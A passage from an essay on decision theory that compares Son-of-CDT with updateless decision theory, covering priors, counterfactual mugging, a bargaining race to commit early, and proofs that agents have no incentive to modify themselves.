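The same test gives an awkward result for Son-of-CDT. Greene starts the experiment when the agent can adopt a decision theory. If the prediction predates the agent's birth, no theory the agent adopts can affect it, and Greene says we would then be testing whatever produced the agent. An agent might first get access to its code at 7am and face a predictor who scanned it at 6am. The split rule beats plain one-boxing by $1,000 if the experiment begins at 7am, but loses by $979,000 if it begins when the agent is first built. So the experimenter must assign the theories before the scan for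 Greene's test to support the defender's claim that the successor earns less.

A causal decision theorist can accept every result of these experiments. The experiments show which theory is best to give an agent at a certain time, and R_CDT gives the same answer. The causal decision theorist disagrees with Greene's inference that the acts recommended by the best theory are the rational ones. That inference is close to No Self-Effacement, so the experiments can't be used to prove that principle.

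### The price of each answer

MacAskill recommends applying the causal standard to everything, including acts, characters and rules. On this view, the right act in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, but the right sort of person to be may be one who cooperates, for example because others can tell what sort of person you are. MacAskill thinks it is misleading to call this "rational irrationality", because that suggests the same thing is both rational and irrational.

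Anyone who takes this view must accept that a person can be right to take the pill even though the act it is meant to produce is wrong, and that the true theory may be bad for those who believe it. Yudkowsky and Soares find it absurd that you might have to hide decision theory textbooks from your daughter in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse. MacAskill replies that the theory you should want her to have depends on the world she lives in. If that world burned followers of FDT at the stake, you would hope that she followed any other theory. This is a fair answer, but causal decision theorists would still have to hide the textbooks wherever predictors are common. The defender in the online discussion also worried that, in practice, people who praise two-boxing as rational will find it harder to one-box, even when they would have wanted to prepare themselves to do so.

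Anyone who ties rationality to success, however, must accept that it is sometimes rational to burn to death to avoid paying $100, at least in the version of Bomb where the simulation saw the bomb. They must also say from what point in time, and by whose probabilities, to measure success. They can't soften the result by pointing out that such cases almost never happen, because anyone who faces the bomb knows that it has happened to them.

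Some people in the online discussion doubted that a correct criterion exists. One compared the situation to voting, where Kenneth Arrow proved that no system for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. This person asked what is left to argue about if everyone agrees that CDT never makes things worse at the moment of choice and that UDT is the better general policy. The participant sympathetic to CDT answered that when two expected features of a thing turn out to conflict, people usually drop one and keep believing in the thing. Someone who finds that maximising happiness sometimes requires torture, for example, doesn't normally conclude that no act is right or wrong. The defender of logical theories asked what would make Don't Make Things Worse correct. If the principle is a tool for getting what we want, the defender thought it a poor one, and if people value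 obeying it for its own sake, they surely don't value it above everything else they could have had.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), an essay on the kind of decision theory popular on the online forum LessWrong, suggests keeping that theory's practical advice but explaining its strange recommendations by something outside decision theory, such as cooperation with one's past self. An agent could then agree with R_CDT that taking the bomb is bad for it and take it anyway, much as a person might keep a promise even when keeping it harms them greatly. This makes the advice easier to understand, but it gives the past self a lot of authority. An agent that never thought about predictors before it saw the bomb made no promise to keep. It would have to work out what an earlier self would have wanted, and the answer may depend on how far back it looks.

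## Do updateless theories escape the problem of the starting point?

A UDT agent always chooses the policy that looks best from before its first observation, whether or not it made any commitment then. People who call Son-of-CDT's cutoff arbitrary usually favour UDT or something like it, and UDT has no such cutoff. A UDT agent takes one box whether the predictor scanned it at six, at eight or on the day it was built. But it ranks policies by a fixed set of beliefs, and somebody has to choose those beliefs.

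Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write UDT's rule as

π* = argmax over π of Eₚ(*u* | π* = π).

Here *u* is utility, π* is the policy the agent actually follows, and Eₚ is the expected value under the agent's prior *p*, its probabilities before any observations. The rule looks much like V(π), the score a CDT agent gives to each policy it could install. But UDT's rule uses a prior instead of the agent's beliefs at *t*, and it includes everything the agent should expect if π is its policy, not only what installing π would cause.

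Son-of-CDT's cutoff fixes both the beliefs the agent uses and the time from which its policy has effects. Scott Garrabrant separates these two issues in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two philosophers at the funder Open Philanthropy. He asks whether an agent should think of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm, and whether it should update on what it learns. The rewrite at seven stops the CDT agent from updating, but the agent still thinks of itself as a physical object whose new policy has effects only from seven onwards. UDT doesn't need a date from which its policy has effects, but it does need a prior.

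### Which earlier beliefs?

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging (2009) shows how much the prior matters. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, she gives the agent $100, provided she predicts it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so CDT and EDT agents keep their money, while a UDT agent still pays.

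Son-of-CDT pays too if the predictor tosses the coin at eight and then examines the agent. But if the agent already knew at seven that the coin had landed heads, it gave tails no weight when it chose its policy, so it refuses to pay. A commenter in an online discussion of successors complained that an agent can rewrite itself to keep caring about possibilities that later observations rule out, but only if those possibilities lie in the future of the rewrite. The commenter wanted values that cover the other possibilities from the start, but admitted being thoroughly confused about how to define them.

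UDT covers them if its prior dates from before the agent learned about the coin, but that prior then affects the agent's choices forever. Suppose one UDT agent's prior gives heads a probability of 0.5 and another's gives it 0.95. Both see the coin land heads, and they now agree about every fact. The first agent pays. The second calculates that paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, and refuses. Shared evidence also fails to settle the disagreement between two Son-of-CDT agents that changed at seven and at ten. Agents who update start from priors too, but shared evidence usually makes their beliefs converge.

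Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) illustrates this drawback with a predictor that comes back a week later and asks for another $10 because of the same coin toss. The agent's prior still gives heads and tails equal weight, so the calculation is the same and the agent pays again. After a year of weekly visits it has lost $520, even though by its own standard each payment was worth $45.

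In the exchange with the philosophers, Demski called the choice of prior a basic problem for UDT and asked how much information the agent should leave out of it. Demski also wondered whether real agents have a prior at all, or only a series of partly coherent states of belief.

### The son of a theory

One online essay extends the name "Son-of-CDT" to every decision theory. The son of a theory X is the theory that an agent following X would modify itself to follow. X is reflectively stable if that theory is X itself.

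The essay objects to sons on two grounds. First, they are opaque. To predict what son-of-X would do, we must work out what X would choose to become, and then how that new agent, which we probably understand less well, would behave. In the case of the copies painted red and blue, for example, nobody could say what the successor would do without knowing whose payoff its parent cared about. Second, sons are unmotivated. Anyone with a good reason to like such an agent would probably have given it its own name instead of naming it after the theory it replaced.

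UDT seems to avoid both, because a UDT agent has no reason to turn itself into anything else. Demski and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is then an equally good one that doesn't. For example, instead of rewiring itself with a soldering iron, a robot could pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have acted. So UDT never strictly prefers to modify itself.

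This theorem doesn't distinguish UDT from Son-of-CDT, because the same proof works with V(π) in place of UDT's expected value. With that substitution, the proof is in effect the argument that the successor would not modify itself. The proof also works for any prior, however foolish, so it can't help us choose one.

The authors are also dissatisfied with it because a single calculation settles every choice in advance, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. They turn instead to Dai's first version of UDT, which picks one response at a time. An agent using that version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for green twice, $5 for red twice and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability *q* to picking green on the other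 occasion, green is worth $10*q* and red is worth $5(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is below 1/3.

Demski and colleagues prove that this version also has no incentive to modify itself, but only after ruling out such traps and making other strong assumptions. For example, they assume that each modification changes only one response. They also assume that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it already knew that choice, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

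### A digit of π

These proofs concern agents with unlimited computing power, but the essay on sons argues that UDT is a son when the agent's computing power is limited.

In a variant of the counterfactual mugging, a very distant digit of π replaces the coin. If the digit is even, the predictor asks for $10, and if it is odd, she pays $100 to an agent that would have paid on even. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit treats even and odd as equally likely, so it expects a policy of paying to earn $45 on average. An agent that has worked out that the digit is even expects the same policy to lose $10. To get the benefit of UDT, the agent has to choose its policy without using the digit.

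If the observation is a coin flip, we can leave it out of the calculation. Leaving out a digit of π is harder, because the agent may compute it while finding the best policy. The agent also cannot ignore the results of all computations, since it is itself a computation. The essay instead proposes giving the part of the agent that chooses the policy too little computing power to find the digit. That part chooses a policy that specifies a response to each possible result of the harder computations.

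Such a policy is the same thing as a program. We can turn a list of responses into a program that computes the digit and looks up what to do, and we can turn any program into a policy by treating its output as the result the agent is waiting for and having the agent do whatever the output specifies. So a severely limited agent is choosing which program to run once it has more computing power, which is what we mean by an agent building its son. If an agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself, its later self is both the updateless version of its earlier self and that earlier self's son.

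The argument leaves open which decision theory the limited agent uses. The essay's author believed people usually take UDT to use EDT here. On that reading, UDT with a computation limit is the son of a limited EDT agent, much as Son-of-CDT is the son of a CDT agent.

*Doubts about Updatelessness*, an essay that grew out of a discussion with Demski, questions whether the example makes sense. Suppose the digit is odd. To decide whether to pay, the predictor must work out what the agent would do if it were even, perhaps by changing the digit wherever she finds the agent computing it. An agent that computes π in a disguised way will still arrive at "odd", conclude that the situation isn't real, and hand over the money because doing so costs it nothing. An agent that computes π openly will arrive at "even" and may refuse. If it does, it misses the prize that the first agent gets because of how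 it thinks rather than what it does. The essay concludes that this version of the problem is unfair, and that such cases have more to do with controlling the predictor's computation than with caring about mathematically impossible worlds.

### How long should the early agent think?

Wei Dai proposed something similar in 2011, called UDT2, and knew that it was hard to decide how much time to give the early agent. If it has too little, its estimates are noisy and it may choose a terrible policy. If it has too much, it learns facts that it would have done better not to act on, and it loses in bargaining.

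Suppose two agents must divide $10. If neither has committed to a demand, they split the money evenly. If only one has committed to demanding $9, and the other finds this out before choosing, the other accepts $1 because it is better than nothing. If both have committed to demanding $9, both get nothing. Let *c* be an agent's probability that the other has committed. Committing is worth $9(1 − *c*), and waiting is worth $1 × *c* + $5(1 − *c*), so committing is better if *c* is below 0.8.

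An agent that thinks long enough to work out that its opponent has committed will settle for $1, but an agent that chooses its policy before working this out may demand $9, and its opponent may have to give way. Each builder therefore has a reason to give its machine less time to think than would otherwise be best, and if both builders do this, both machines may get nothing. Dai saw no way to avoid this race. The essay describes a plan to treat the time limit as an adjustable setting and prove that agents do well when it is high enough, but concedes that this wouldn't tell anyone where to set it. Years later, Dai was unsure whether UDT was even on the right track.

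Yudkowsky is more optimistic. He objects, in a reply to Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, to the idea that updateless agents have reason to fear information. He argues that they respond to what they learn as their past self would have wanted, so learning something can't hurt them unless some perverse agent punishes them for knowing it, even though doing so leaves that agent worse off.

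Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but the hard question is whether its *actions* should depend on what it learns. If they do, it can respond well to its situation, but others may exploit the dependence. The agent must use its prior to decide, and agents with different priors may make choices that clash, like two agents who each put *c* at 0.3 and both demand $9. Soto doesn't expect greater intelligence to remove the problem, since the opponents also become more intelligent, just as a player who improves at Go finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself.

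One participant in that discussion suggested that agents should instead update on everything they compute and nothing they observe. They would then never have a reason to avoid thinking, and UDT would need a prior but no computation limit. Such an agent refuses to pay in the π case once it knows that the digit is even. The participant accepted this loss and doubted that such cases are common. Soto answered that they may be common in bargaining, and that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing before they think. I find the suggestion attractive, but it only keeps an agent from committing too early itself. An opponent that committed first still gets the $9.

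A bad starting point may do less damage than this suggests, because an updateless agent often behaves like one that updates. Demski and colleagues show this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. The predictor first lets the agent watch some tosses. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after seeing these same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay only if that chance is below 10/11. After ten heads in a row, the estimate is 11/12, so the agent should refuse. If the predictor instead averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay. An agent should avoid updating only when others respond to what it would have done had it learned something else.

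Demski and colleagues want agents to treat the results of computations in the same way, so that better thinking later can make up for bad early beliefs. They don't yet know how to do this.

### Letting the prior change

Others have tried to make the starting point revisable. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that when an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never thought of, it should work out a new prior that includes the possibility and judge its old commitments by that prior. In a later discussion, one of them added that philosophical reflection on how to choose a prior may also justify a revision. Son-of-CDT could use a rule like this, since it has no guidance for situations it thought impossible at seven. But the rule wouldn't apply to the repeated mugging, because the agent knew all along that the coin might land heads.

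*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, divides the prior into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a negotiation. If they reach no deal, the agent updates as usual. Otherwise it picks the policy with the largest product of gains over that fallback, which is John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. In the simple mugging, if the only hypothesis is that the coin is fair, paying has an expected gain of $45, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying leaves the heads hypothesis $10 worse off than no deal, so on this problem alone the agent keeps its money. The designer therefore has to choose both a prior and a way to divide it.

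Another proposal lets the limited agent keep learning, but much more slowly than the agent it advises. The limited agent would probably recommend paying the weekly $10 for a long time and then stop. The proposal's proponent thinks no theory can do fundamentally better, because an agent can't both act on information and get the benefits of not acting on it.

The most recent work doesn't settle the choice of prior either. According to *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), Demski's follow-up paper no longer assumes that self-modification is a special kind of act that always works. Instead, it gives every act some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, which makes the results on stability more realistic. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the site of the research mentoring programme MATS, reports that he has since set these questions aside to study trust between agents that do update.

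### Is the difference one of kind?

| | Son-of-CDT | UDT with a computation limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy can influence | Whatever installing it at *t* could cause | Whatever depends on the algorithm's output, at any date |
| Beliefs about the world | Those the agent had at *t* | The prior |
| Thinking done before choosing | Whatever the agent had done by *t* | Whatever the limit allows |
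| What determines all this | When the agent got access to its code | The designer's choice |

UDT and Son-of-CDT differ in kind on what a policy can influence. A UDT agent refuses to pay in Retro Blackmail no matter how old the researcher's copy of its code is. No choice of *t* protects Son-of-CDT in the same way against every predictor, because some predictors may have gathered their information before the agent existed.

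I think Son-of-CDT and UDT differ only in degree in the beliefs and thinking they start from. A CDT agent that rewrites itself in its first second has seen little and thought little, which is roughly where a designer might start a UDT agent. A limit on how much a UDT agent computes before choosing its policy also works much like the date on which a CDT agent rewrites itself. If a UDT agent works out within its limit that a rival has committed to demanding $9, it may treat this as settled and accept $1, just as Son-of-CDT treats a scan made before the rewrite as settled and takes both boxes. Both agents gain something by choosing early, but also by thinking first.

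UDT's designer has more freedom, since a program can start with a short calculation whenever somebody runs it, while a CDT agent can't go back and rewrite itself sooner. But a designer who studies the rivals' commitments before setting the limit is using the information the limit should keep out. Soto makes the same point about any procedure for deciding which information to use. Either the procedure depends on all the information, and the agent loses the advantage of ignoring some of it, or it doesn't, and the agent must again rely on its early beliefs.

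The part of the problem that UDT solves may hardly matter for humans. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* argues that people face almost no Son-of-CDT problem, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves well enough to tell whether they would adopt FDT or only commit themselves from now on.

Even for updateless theories, how far back to look is an open question. In the discussion of that essay, one participant considered the kind of cooperation with distant civilisations that Oesterheld describes. The participant suggested that if we set aside nearly everything we have learned, we have no particular reason to think that our own values are common in the universe, so perhaps we should give more weight to other values. The essay's author objected that this sets aside everything we know about human civilisation but selectively keeps the belief that the universe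 is very large, which we learned from human physicists.
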